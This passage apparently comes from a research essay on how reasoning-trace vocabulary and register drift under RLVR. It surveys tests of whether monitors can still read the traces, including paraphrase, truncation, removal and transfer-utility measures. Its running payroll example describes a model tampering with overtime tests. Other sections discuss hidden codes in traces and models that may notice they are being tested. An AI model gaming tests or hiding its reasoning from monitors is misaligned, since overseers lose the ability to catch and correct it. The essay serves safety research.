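A newspaper article is a poor standard for judging a reasoning trace. Journalists write for strangers and revise their work, whereas a model trained with RLVR has no reader to satisfy and can't edit what it has already written. Any trace will therefore look strange compared with a newspaper article, even at the first checkpoint.

Private notes are a better match because their writers also leave out whatever they don't need. Transcripts of people solving problems aloud contain similar hesitations and restarts, and worked mathematics has the same formal steps. A model whose traces move from worked solutions towards private notes has changed register but still writes the way people do. Traces that moved away from all of these human texts would be a better reason to worry about legibility.

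The researcher needs notes from many people, because a model could look normal compared with one writer and very odd compared with another. In a survey of diaries, the linguists Liliane Haegeman and Tabea Ihsane found that the share of statements with the subject left out ranged from 2% to 92% across writers.

Each part of a trace also needs to be compared with text of the same kind, such as plans with plans. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) applies a theory of how people solve mathematics problems to traces, labelling each sentence with its kind of episode, such as planning or verifying. People probably write plans and calculations differently, and models may too. If training makes a model check its work more often, the average register of its traces could change even though it plans, calculates and checks in the same style as before. Profiling each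 kind of episode separately would show whether the style within each had changed.

### What register studies have found

Most of the evidence comes from finished prose. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) asked six models to continue 500-word extracts from speech, fiction, news and other genres. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nominalisations 2.1 times as often as people did, and agentless passives about half as often. Its writing was dense and full of nouns, even when the extract was informal.

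The Llama models in the study come close to a comparison between checkpoints, because each size had a base version and an instruction-tuned version. Only the base versions used most features at nearly human rates. Model size affected style much less than tuning did. Post-training can therefore change a model's grammar a good deal, but the study tested instruction tuning, not RLVR.

Reinhart and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the source of a text from its grammatical features. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model. A researcher could train a similar classifier to tell early traces from late ones on the same problems. If it did no better than chance on new problems, the features it used would show no detectable change in register. It would have to be trained on traces because the study's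 classifiers did much worse on scientific abstracts from a different model.

Nobody appears to have run Biber's full analysis on reasoning traces from successive checkpoints, but some studies have counted single features. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that, on a set of tasks called H-ARC, traces that led to wrong answers contained 0.435 more hedges per 1,000 characters than traces that led to right ones. On a second set, called Cortes, the estimated difference was larger, at 0.817, but so uncertain that the true difference could be zero. As with "wait", researchers should therefore count hedges separately in correct and wrong attempts.

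Developers can also change a model's register deliberately. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that tended to deliberate in its ordinary answers. The developers reduced the reward for correct responses according to how many words like "wait", "actually" and "hmm" they contained. Near the end of training, the average response to a mathematics problem contained 0.6 of these words, against 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters differed less, at 0.21 against 0.75, which implies that the responses were also about 70% shorter. The penalty did not apply to the model's reasoning on mathematics problems. If it had, a fall in "wait" would have been poor evidence that the model had become more confident, because the model could have earned the reward by avoiding the word while remaining just as uncertain.

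### One passage in three forms

Simple feature counts can confuse notes with nonsense. Here is an invented passage from the payroll example in full English:

"The employee worked 46 hours, and the limit is 40. The company owes her 6 hours of overtime, but the program paid for 5. The loop probably skips the last hour. I will check it."

In note form, it might read:

"Employee worked 46 hours, limit 40. Company owes 6 hours overtime, program paid 5. Loop probably skips last hour. Will check."

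The broken form contains exactly the same words as the notes, in a different order:

"Owes 40 worked hour last, employee company. Paid hours skips 46 limit program, loop 5. Overtime probably hours 6 check will."

| Feature | Full English | Note form | Broken form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, including numbers | 35 | 21 | 21 |
| Articles | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Pronouns | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Nouns | 9 | 9 | 9 |
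| Hedges ("probably") | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finite verbs | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Finite verbs with their own subject just before them, ignoring adverbs | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Only the last row distinguishes the notes from the broken text. Every measure that ignores word order, including keyness and TTR, would give the two the same score. Real traces are rarely this scrambled, but these measures also miss the scrambling when it affects the word order of only some sentences.

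The notes leave out 14 words (40% of the passage), but a reader can restore nearly all of them without reordering the rest. The broken version does need reordering, and a reader who hadn't seen the original couldn't tell who owes what to whom.

Leaving out small words also distorts the rates of other words. Nouns make up 26% of the full version and 43% of the notes, although both contain the same nine nouns. On Biber's first dimension, the higher share of nouns and the loss of "I" would move the notes towards the informational end, so the model would seem to have started writing official reports. The hedging rate also rises from 29 to 48 per 1,000 words, although the model is no less certain. Counting hedges per verb would remove nearly all of that increase. Using private notes as the comparison would keep the researcher from mistaking a clipped style for a formal one.

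### How people leave words out

People follow rules when they leave words out of their notes. Haegeman (2013), in *The syntax of registers*, takes an example from Sylvia Plath's diary, "Dreamt that I picked up a New Yorker." Plath drops the first "I" but keeps the second, even though a reader could supply it just as easily. English diarists can drop the subject of a main clause but not that of a subordinate clause. They also keep the subject in questions, so they don't write "When will see her again?"

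Recipes and headlines have their own rules about which words can be dropped. A recipe can tell the cook to put potatoes in a pan and "bring to the boil", leaving out the object. But it can't leave out the object in "before you drain", because there the verb has a subject, "you". A headline writer can drop every article in "Beverly Hills housewife finds rare gold coin", or keep only the one at the beginning, but keeping only the one before "rare gold coin" sounds wrong. Haegeman concludes that how easily a word can be recovered from context helps explain which words people drop, but doesn't fully explain it.

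A researcher could look for the same regularity in traces. If a checkpoint drops the subject in 300 of 1,000 main clauses and 2 of 500 subordinate clauses, it is following the diary rule. If it drops 300 and 150, the rate is 30% in both, so it is no longer following the rule. Annotators would probably have to mark the clauses, since a parser may misread clipped ones. A model that broke the rule might still be following another one. Italian, for example, allows a missing subject in subordinate clauses, although its verb endings usually show who the subject is and English ones often don't.

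Dropped objects could provide another test. *Object drop and article drop in reduced written register* proposes that writers of English notes can drop an object only where they can also drop articles. If so, a model writing in ordinary note form should rarely drop objects, as in "Will check", while keeping all its articles.

The position of the missing articles may also follow a pattern. Lemke, Horch and Reich (2017), in *Optimal encoding!*, studied newspaper headlines on the hypothesis that principles of information theory constrain where writers omit articles. For traces, a researcher could measure how predictable each noun is from the words before it,

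surprisal = −log₂ p(word | earlier words)

and see whether the model drops articles mainly at one end of the scale. If it did so at every checkpoint, that would suggest a stable style. A pattern that gave way to random omissions would suggest that the style was breaking down.

Even regular notes can leave out information an overseer needs. In 30 pages of Virginia Woolf's diary, Ihsane counted 111 dropped subjects that referred to someone or something, of which only 53 were "I" and 41 were third person. If a trace contains "Disabled overtime test", the missing subject could be the model or the engineer who worked on the program last week. The context would usually show which, but a monitor given only a short extract might have to guess.

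### Why length penalties favour notes

Developers often want shorter traces, which cost less to generate. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of ways to shorten reasoning, describes adding a length penalty to the reward as a primary strategy. A simple version for correct answers is

reward = 1 − λ · (number of tokens)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and a wrong answer earns 0. Writing in notes is an easy way to raise this reward, because it removes words without removing any steps from the reasoning.

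Suppose a model solves a problem in all four attempts, twice in full English with 1,000 tokens each and twice in notes with 600 each. With λ at 0.0001, the rewards are 0.90 and 0.94. The mean is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* gives the notes an advantage of +1 and the full English −1. Making the penalty ten times weaker changes the rewards to 0.990 and 0.994, but the advantages stay the same because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap between the rewards. With this formula, even a very small penalty puts strong pressure on the wording if the model always gets the problem right.

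On harder problems, the length penalty affects the advantages much less than whether the answer is right. If the first example also included four wrong attempts, the advantages would be about +1.04 for the notes and +0.96 for the full English, so training would reinforce both styles almost equally. If a length penalty causes note form, then note form should spread fastest on problems that are already easy for the model. Sullivan and Koller instead expect drift in general to be largest on tasks that are new to the model. Grouping problems by the base model's success rate could help to tell the two patterns apart.

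Penalties vary in design, which would affect this prediction. The survey describes one by Ling and colleagues that is more lenient on longer responses, to leave room for reasoning on hard questions. Su and Cardie adjust the strength of their penalty according to the model's accuracy during training. In the LCPO method, the prompt gives a target length and the reward depends partly on meeting it, so a generous target would weaken the incentive to write in notes.

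A model can also shorten its trace by leaving out steps. Suppose a trace has ten steps of 35 words each, or 350 words in total. The model could cut it to 210 words by condensing each step to a 21-word note or by writing only six of the steps in full. The length penalty is the same for both, but an overseer can read the whole argument only in the first version, because the second omits four steps. A study of drift should therefore count steps as well as words.

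Some shorthand saves no tokens. When DeepSeek-V3.2 worked on puzzles about animals, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". The LessWrong participant who reported this found that each full name takes one token and each abbreviation takes two. One passage took 92 tokens in the model's shorthand and 89 with the names written out. This is hard to explain if the length penalty taught the model an efficient new code, but it makes sense if the model was imitating how people write notes.

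A model may reason more briefly if its earlier reasoning is written in notes. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026), researchers rewrote ten of a DeepSeek model's reasoning histories in several styles and had the model continue from each. Compared with a "clean" version, the median length of the new reasoning fell by 24.5% after relaxed prose, 30.1% after telegraphic notes and 37.4% after an even terser version. Every run still succeeded. But most of the reduction was already present with relaxed prose, and only 6 of the 30 sets of runs got steadily shorter as the style became terser. The versions also differed in length and wording, so the experiment can't show that grammar caused the difference.

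### Mixing languages

Bilingual people often switch languages mid-conversation or mid-sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Their words keep their usual meanings, though a listener who knows only one of the languages may not understand them. The mixture of English and Chinese in R1-Zero's traces is therefore not by itself evidence that the model had stopped using words in their normal senses. A bilingual overseer, or a monitor that can translate, might follow the traces easily.

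Some of the Chinese in DeepSeek's traces contains human typing errors. In one example from the LessWrong debate, a model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The final characters of the two phrases sound the same, so someone typing Chinese by sound could easily choose the wrong one. A model doesn't use a keyboard, so it probably learned the mistake from people's hurried writing.

DeepSeek calculated R1's language-consistency reward as follows:

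language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A 200-word trace with 20 Chinese words would score 0.9 on an English problem. The reward depends on each word's language, not its meaning, so it could keep a trace in English without keeping it intelligible. The phrase "vantage illusions marinade", for example, would score 1.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek reported a drop in performance with this reward, while another team found that single-language responses were more accurate on logic puzzles. To investigate, Wang and colleagues identified the language of each line in traces from a range of reasoning models. They measured mixing by the entropy of the languages' shares of lines, which is zero when every line is in the same language.

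Mixing was rare when the problem was in English or Chinese, but much more common in some other languages. It also increased with difficulty. For a Llama model trained on R1's outputs, average entropy rose from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.39 on college mathematics. Comparing checkpoints on this measure therefore also requires giving them the same problems. Final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question.

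Training on another model's outputs can also make language mixing more common. On logic puzzles in six languages, the Llama model's average entropy was 0.23 after training on R1's outputs, up from 0.07 before. Two Qwen models showed smaller increases.

Wang and colleagues then blocked every script except one while the models reasoned. Restricting them to Latin or Chinese characters raised accuracy considerably, by up to 110%. This is compatible with DeepSeek's result because, on an Arabic problem, a model restricted to the Latin alphabet can reason in English, whereas a language-consistency reward would push it to reason in Arabic. Both results could arise because models reason better in the languages they know best. The mix of scripts in the models' internal representations also resembled the mix in their traces, which makes it less likely that the mixing is a code for hiding something.

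### Traces that turn into English

The clearest measured example of a change in language during RLVR comes from *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025). The researchers translated school arithmetic problems into five languages and trained small models on them, rewarding correct answers. They removed formulas from the traces and used the script of each remaining word to calculate what share was in the language of the problem. Some models switched almost entirely to English:

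| Language of the problems | Model | Correct answers | Words in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | Llama | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Ukrainian | Qwen | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |
| Thai | Llama | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
| Thai | Qwen | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |

Llama switched abruptly to English during its Ukrainian run. Between about step 100 and step 250, Ukrainian almost vanished from its traces and accuracy rose sharply. According to the researchers, the model occasionally tried reasoning in English and succeeded more often when it did, so training reinforced English.

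The Thai results complicate this explanation. Llama improved by about 16 percentage points in Thai, nearly as much as in Ukrainian, while still writing mostly in Thai. Switching to English may have been the easier way to raise the score, but Llama could also improve without making most of that switch.

Harder problems made the switch to English more likely. After 2,000 steps on Korean arithmetic alone, 94.0% of the words in Qwen's traces were Korean. With more difficult problems added, the figure was 14.5%. This fits Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis about new tasks, except that the model already knew English and didn't have to invent a way of writing.

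A language-consistency reward almost completely prevented the switch in the Ukrainian run, but accuracy dropped modestly. In a Korean version, the share of Korean words rose from 71.6% to 75.2%, while the score on a general-knowledge test fell from 31.5% to 31.0%. The model trained with harder problems scored 33.4% and wrote only 23.4% of its words in Korean. The loss of accuracy from keeping the original language seems fairly small in these small models, but it may be greater in a large one.

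Whether such a switch helps an overseer depends on which languages the overseer can read. On the legibility scale that Emmons and colleagues use, a trace in a different language from the prompt gets the lowest score. A Ukrainian user might well agree with that score, but an English-speaking safety team would find Llama's later traces easier to read than its earlier ones. A study of drift should record the languages separately from how clearly the model writes in each.

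### Counting scripts

Counting characters from other alphabets is a cheap way to monitor mixing in English traces. Unlike labelling whole lines, it can detect a single Chinese word in an English sentence. The system card that OpenAI published for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, includes a count of this kind by Apollo Research:

| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin script |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% |
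| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% |

The figure for GPT-5.3-Codex is about 34 times that for GPT-5, a log ratio of 5.1. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, that is about 55 tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex and one or two for GPT-5. These are finished models, so the counts don't show when the change happened or which part of training caused it.

A script count misses French and Spanish because they use the Latin alphabet, and it may include Greek letters from formulas unless the researcher removes them. Tokenizers also break words into more pieces in some scripts than in others, which is another reason to count words instead of tokens.

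Apollo reported that the foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, which is how bilingual people use them. They were also more common when the model's reasoning had degenerated into repetitive loops. The 0.55% average therefore combines translatable words with words from passages that may mean very little in any language. Apollo could separate the two by reporting one rate for loops and another for the rest of the text. If most of the rise came from loops, GPT-5.3-Codex's problem would be more with repetition than with language. If it came from the other text, a monitor that reads Chinese might be enough for oversight.

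## Do the unusual words matter, and can others read them?

Word counts can establish that "marinade" has become common in a model's traces. They can't establish whether the word helps the model reach its answers, or whether another reader can follow a passage that contains it. Either answer is possible to each question, which gives four combinations:

| | Another reader can follow the odd text | Another reader can't follow it |
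|---|---|---|
| It helps the model | Monitoring can still work, perhaps with a glossary or a translator | The overseer misses part of the reasoning |
| It doesn't help the model | Mostly harmless, though an overseer may mistake it for the reason behind an answer | The overseer can skip it, but only after establishing that it is useless |

The worst case for an overseer is text that helps the model but that nobody else can follow. An overseer can't identify this case by reading, because incomprehensible text looks the same whether or not it helps the model.

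Even when a trace is clear, reading it is a poor way to tell which parts matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had language models pick out the steps of a trace that contributed most to success. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. To find out whether unusual text helps, researchers have to change the trace and see what happens to the answer.

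### Removing the odd passages

The simplest experiment is to delete the odd passages, have the model answer from what remains, and see how its accuracy changes. Jose did this for the 2025 paper on illegible traces. According to Sullivan and Koller, removing the illegible parts considerably reduced performance. They infer that the text is useful to the model, and so legible to it, even if it seems like nonsense to people.

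That would be the worst of the four combinations, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. Jose has since accepted that bad set-ups contaminated the paper's results, so somebody should repeat the removal test on traces from a properly configured server. Jose himself has also objected that a model might do worse simply because an edited trace no longer looks like its own writing.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) provides the best support for this objection. The researchers interrupted nine open models partway through traces that had led to correct answers, altered the text so far, and let each model continue eight times. One alteration paraphrased the whole trace up to that point. The models usually still succeeded, but on mathematics problems paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than inserting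 false statements or random characters.

The rewriting had removed much of the doubt the models expressed. In untouched traces, about 15% of sentences questioned the reasoning before them, compared with 7% in the rewritten text and 8% in what the models wrote next. After an early rewrite, several models also produced traces about 60% shorter. They seem to have continued in the more confident style and checked their work less. A fall in accuracy after rewording is therefore not enough to show that the original words had a hidden meaning.

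But unfamiliar text isn't always harmful. In the same experiments, most models nearly always recovered when random characters made up a third of a step, or when a Wikipedia paragraph replaced the step. They could keep reasoning afterwards and redo any lost work, which isn't possible in a removal test that requires an immediate answer. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) even reports that deleting a failed approach from a partial trace raised accuracy by roughly 8–14%. The objection is therefore a reason to add controls, but it can't explain every result.

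A model might also detect the editing, infer that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found little sign that four open models could detect such changes. Even when warned that someone might have altered their traces, the models detected changes only slightly more often than chance. On two of the three benchmarks, most results were no better than chance even when the whole second half of the trace was missing. But the rewriting experiment suggests that a change can affect a model that doesn't recognise it.

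A better control would keep the trace looking like the model's own work. The researcher could compare the intact trace with two edited versions, one with the odd passages deleted and one with them replaced by equally long odd passages from the same checkpoint's traces on other problems. If the model got 80% right with the intact traces, 78% with the replacements and 70% with the deletions, losing the original content would explain only 2 points of the 10-point drop from deletion. The other 8 would come from having less text, or less familiar text, as Jose's idea of "vestigially useful" tokens would predict. If the replacements also gave 70%, the content probably mattered, though the researcher would have to check that the replacement passages weren't misleading the model.

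The model should generate a new answer from each of the three versions of the trace, including the intact one. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) points out that answering again from a stored trace can alone change the result. Comparing the answer from the edited trace with the original answer would mix that effect with the effect of the deletion.

### Rewording the trace

A paraphrase test rewords a trace while keeping its meaning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes a strong version, in which a second system rewrites the trace after every step or every few steps and removes anything without a clear meaning to people. If the reasoning model performs and behaves much as before, it probably doesn't depend on illegible reasoning. Even very strong paraphrasing can't fully rule out hidden messages, and it can moderately reduce the performance of a model that hasn't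 trained with it.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turn the test into a score. Let p be the probability that the model gives its original answer after its own trace, and p′ the probability after a paraphrase of that trace. Then

paraphrasability = (ln p′ − ln p) / −(ln p′ + ln p)

A score of 0 means the rewording made no difference, and a score near −1 means the answer depended heavily on the exact words. Two companion scores, necessity and substantivity, reverse the sign, so higher is better for both. Necessity compares the trace with no trace, and substantivity compares it with an equally long trace about an irrelevant task.

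To test the scores, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of an OLMo model to reason badly in known ways. One copy learned to write its reasoning in a fixed code, another to write about an unrelated task before answering, and a third to write its reasoning after the prompt had given it the answer. They report that the scores distinguished the three copies. The warning signs appeared at different rates during training, so such tests are worth running at every checkpoint.

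The scores can mislead when a model is nearly certain of its answer. If rewording lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.50, paraphrasability is −0.74. If it lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.95, the score is −0.67, which is almost as low even though the probability fell by only 0.04. Models often become more certain during training, so a study of checkpoints should report the probabilities as well.

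Another difficulty is that the paraphraser may misinterpret odd vocabulary. If a coding model uses "marinade" to mean disabling a test, a paraphraser might write "soak", and the reasoning would lose a step. A fall in accuracy could therefore mean that the paraphraser lost part of the meaning, or only that the model does worse without its usual style. Unchanged accuracy is easier to interpret, because either the odd words had no effect or the paraphraser rendered them correctly, and an overseer would welcome both.

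### Cutting the trace short

A truncation test keeps the beginning of a trace and discards the rest. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) kept only the first quarter of each trace and added a first-person sentence stating that the model had enough information to answer. Nearly half of the originally correct answers remained correct.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that once a model has formed its final answer, the remaining steps have little or no influence on it, even when the model seems to be challenging or rechecking its work. Odd words in those steps would look useless in a removal test even if the same words mattered earlier in the trace. Researchers should therefore record where in the trace each odd passage falls.

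Truncation could also avoid the problem of unfamiliar text, because a truncated trace contains only the model's own unedited writing. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define the potential of a partial trace as the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from there. They estimate it by sampling 128 continuations and calculating the fraction that reach the right answer. A researcher could measure the potential just before and just after a passage with odd vocabulary.

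If the potential rose from 40% to 60%, the passage probably helped. With 128 continuations each, two estimates of the same 40% chance can easily differ by 6 percentage points, so the researcher would have to average over many passages. These should come from both failed and successful traces, because useless text could seem to help if the researcher studied only the successes. Bachmann and colleagues prove that in traces with a correct final answer, the potential never falls on average from one token to the next.

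A flat potential would be harder to interpret. It could mean that the passage was useless, or that it contained a necessary step the model can reliably reproduce. The important steps aren't always the ones a person would choose. In one trace, the potential rose only slightly when a Qwen model completed the hardest part of the algebra, and much more when the model finished what looked like an easy substitution.

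### Having outside models guess the answer

A partial-trace test checks whether another reader can follow a trace by showing that reader only the beginning and having them predict the final answer. Sullivan and Koller used this test to compare traces from three small models after RLVR and after supervised fine-tuning. They trained each model by both methods with five random seeds, making 30 runs on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Then they cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave the beginnings to three small instruction-tuned models.

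The readers did not see the question, so they couldn't simply solve the problem themselves. A prediction counted as a success if it matched the trained model's answer, even when that answer was wrong, because the aim was to measure whether the readers could follow the reasoning. At each cut, Sullivan and Koller subtracted the success rate on the fine-tuned models' traces from the rate on the RLVR models' traces. The scores below are the areas under the resulting curves, and a negative score means that the RLVR traces were harder to follow:

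| Readers | Checkpoints compared | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside models | Best of each run | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Outside models | Matched for accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Sibling runs | Best of each run | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Sibling runs | Matched for accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Matching the checkpoints for accuracy hardly changed the scores with outside readers, so differences in accuracy don't explain the gap for Llama and Gemma.

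The effect is probably small. If the horizontal axis ran from 0 to 0.9, Qwen's score of 0.56 would require an average gap of 62 percentage points, which is hardly possible when readers can guess so little from the early pieces. The axis must be in units of roughly a tenth of a trace, which would make Llama's −0.24 an average gap of about 3 points. The gap is presumably larger near the end, where readers have seen more of the trace.

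Sullivan and Koller also checked whether the models were using their traces. They replaced each trace with one of similar length from another problem, which lowered the probability of the original answer in every run, by 0.69 in one of the RLVR runs with Llama. The content of the traces therefore mattered, but this doesn't show that their unusual wording did.

The test does not measure vocabulary directly, so the order of the reasoning could also have contributed to the gap. In a problem about DVD sales, the fine-tuned Llama's trace begins with a calculation, "His first 3 customers bought 3 * 1 = 3 DVDs". The RLVR version's trace begins with the number of customers and how many of them bought one DVD each. Both openings are in plain English, but a reader who sees only the first third of the RLVR trace has less of the calculation to work from. Rewriting the RLVR traces in ordinary wording,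 with the steps in the same order, would show how much of the gap was due to the words.

A reader can predict the answer correctly even when the trace doesn't make sense. In another problem, Lily made 50 friends and Amy made 20 more than Lily. After RLVR, Gemma correctly gives Amy 70 friends but then gives Lily 100, and reaches the right total of 120 by adding 20 to 100. A reader who stopped before the last line would probably add 70 and 100, but one who saw "100 + 20" would answer 120 and count as having followed the reasoning, although the reasoning is wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) similarly argues that correct answers and correct traces don't reliably go together in grade-school mathematics.

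### Can sibling runs read each other?

The sibling scores use the other four runs of the same model and training method in place of the outside readers. Sullivan and Koller conclude from the negative scores for Llama and Gemma that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction. If they are right, training a monitor on the same problems might not teach it the other model's language.

However, the gap is smaller with sibling readers than with outside readers in all four comparisons for Llama and Gemma, so the siblings may share some of the same habits. The two kinds of reader also differ in ability and received different prompts, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Differences in ability may also affect Qwen's positive scores, because its RLVR runs were better at arithmetic than its fine-tuned runs (79% against 63%) and so may have been better at reading any trace. Some of that advantage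 remained in the matched comparison.

A crossed design, in which both kinds of model read both kinds of trace, would separate a reader's skill from its familiarity with a style. Suppose RLVR readers correctly predict 55% of the answers from fine-tuned traces and 50% from RLVR traces, while fine-tuned readers predict 65% and 45%. Switching to RLVR traces lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points for the RLVR readers and 20 for the fine-tuned readers. The 15-point difference would be evidence of a shared dialect, even though the RLVR readers are worse at reading fine-tuned traces.

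These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their responses were limited to 256 tokens. We can't infer from this experiment how legible a frontier model's trace would be after thousands of words.

### Helping a weaker model finish

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, carried out a much larger partial-trace test, with 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models. The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission tests. Two weaker models, with about 1 and 4 billion parameters, received the beginning of a trace and had to continue it to an answer. If μ(x) is their accuracy after reading the first x% of the traces, the stronger model's transfer utility is

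transfer utility = average of μ(x) over x = 2, 4, …, 100

A high score means that the trace helps weaker models throughout, not just on the last line. A second score measures how evenly that help is spread across the trace. It is zero if the weaker models always first succeed at the same point, and highest if they are equally likely to first succeed at any point.

Roytburg and colleagues found a modest negative correlation (−0.39) between accuracy and transfer utility across the 12 models, which barely changed when they controlled for length. They describe this as a trade-off between capability and legibility. GPT-OSS-120B fits this pattern, as it was the most accurate model, at 81%, but ranked 11th for transfer utility. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 are exceptions. Kimi K2 ranked third for accuracy and first for transfer utility, while DeepSeek-R1 was close behind on accuracy and ranked third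 for transfer utility.

Longer traces generally helped more, with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens per trace and ranked 7th, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and ranked 2nd. A long trace leaves fewer gaps for a weak reader to fill. It also has more chances to mention the answer early, so the researchers recalculated the scores without any piece that already contained the answer. The new rankings agreed well with the original ones.

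The result depends on the reader as well as the trace. When von Recum and colleagues had QwQ-32B take over traces from two weaker models, it succeeded on 97% and 98% of the problems. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model took over QwQ's traces, it succeeded on only 67%. All the models could solve these problems unaided, so QwQ might have recovered from a trace it didn't understand. A study of training should therefore use the same readers at every checkpoint and also measure how well they do with no trace. An effect should be visible even across model families, since Bachmann and colleagues found that a small Qwen model solved more competition problems after reading as little as 20% of a trace from stronger models, including GPT-OSS-20B.

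Transfer utility has so far been used to compare finished models that differ in size, developer and training data, so the results can't show whether vocabulary drift caused any of the differences in their scores. GPT-OSS-120B may have ranked low because it skips steps that a weak model needs, in which case a glossary wouldn't help.

### Grading legibility and coverage

Emmons and colleagues separate unclear wording from missing steps by having a language model grade each trace for legibility and coverage. Legibility uses the scale from 0 to 4 described earlier. Coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. A complete German solution to an English question gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. The trace "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5", given for the hypotenuse of a triangle with sides of 3 and 4, gets 4 for legibility but only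 2 for coverage because it omits most of the derivation.

The researchers tested the grader by damaging good traces. Replacing words with nonsense, or imitating the style of known problematic traces, reduced the average legibility score to half of the maximum or less. Removing an important step reduced coverage while often leaving legibility high. They then graded traces from correct answers to difficult problems, and gave the averages as percentages of the maximum:

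| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

These scores suggest that the extreme vocabulary in o3's traces was rare in other developers' models in 2025. But they are so close to the maximum that a gradual change could go unnoticed. A legibility score of 99% could mean that 4% of the traces contain a few unintelligible phrases and the rest are perfectly clear. If that share doubled, the score would fall only to 98%. A study of drift should therefore report the percentage of traces below the top grade at each checkpoint.

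GPT-OSS-120B scored almost perfectly here but came 11th of 12 for transfer utility. The two tests used different tasks and different readers. The grader here was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which might fill in a missing step without flagging it, while a model with 1 billion parameters would get stuck. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's own abilities affect which steps it requires a trace to spell out.

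The researchers excluded wrong answers because a confused model tends to write a confused trace, and they wanted to measure legibility separately from ability. That makes sense for comparing models, but a study of odd vocabulary should also grade the wrong answers as a separate group, since they may contain more strange text. The researchers also advise against using the grades as a training reward, because a model could learn to satisfy the grader without becoming easier to monitor.

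The coverage grade could make a removal test more informative. Suppose a researcher deletes the odd passages and the grader still finds every necessary step in what remains. If the model's accuracy falls anyway, and replacing the passages with others from the same checkpoint doesn't restore it, the deleted text probably helped the model in a way the grader couldn't detect. That would be much better evidence of useful but unreadable text than a fall in accuracy alone.

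### Following a trace is not the same as catching misconduct

In most of these tests, a reader succeeds by working out where the reasoning leads, but a monitor has to judge whether the model is doing something wrong. In the payroll case described earlier, the model replaces the expected overtime figures with the program's current output. A reader could stop halfway through the trace and correctly predict that the payroll test will pass, and a grader could give the trace full marks for legibility and coverage, without either of them noticing the tampering.

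A monitor can also flag a problem in a trace that these readers can't follow to its conclusion. For example, the words "fudge the overtime test" could be enough to raise the alarm, even if the rest of the trace were unreadable shorthand.

In a test closer to what a monitor does, Roytburg and colleagues had weak models judge whether traces contained a wrong solution. In one version, a stronger model had inserted an error partway through the trace and carried it to the end. On mathematics, traces with higher transfer utility were easier to check. Transfer utility's correlation with precision, the share of flagged traces that really were wrong, was 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for errors the models had made themselves. On graduate-level science, the correlation for inserted errors disappeared after controlling for length, probably because the weak models didn't know enough science to recognise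 a false statement.

A monitor looking for misconduct could have the same difficulty without information about what the model was allowed to do. In the payroll case, it would need evidence that the expected figures were right, or at least that the model had no permission to change them. The correlation on mathematics also comes from comparing different models, and Roytburg and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that making a model's traces more legible would make it easier to monitor.

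## Which signs predict that monitoring will fail?

Odd vocabulary is a warning sign only if monitors go on to miss more misconduct, because a trace can become harder to read and still contain everything a monitor needs. To check this, researchers need tasks where they already know what the model did, and a score for how well a monitor detects it from the trace.

### Scoring a monitor

Accuracy is a poor score because misconduct is usually rare. If a model tampers with tests in 1% of its tasks, a monitor that never raises the alarm is right 99% of the time. OpenAI's monitorability evaluations use a score called g-mean², which in its simplest form is

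g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

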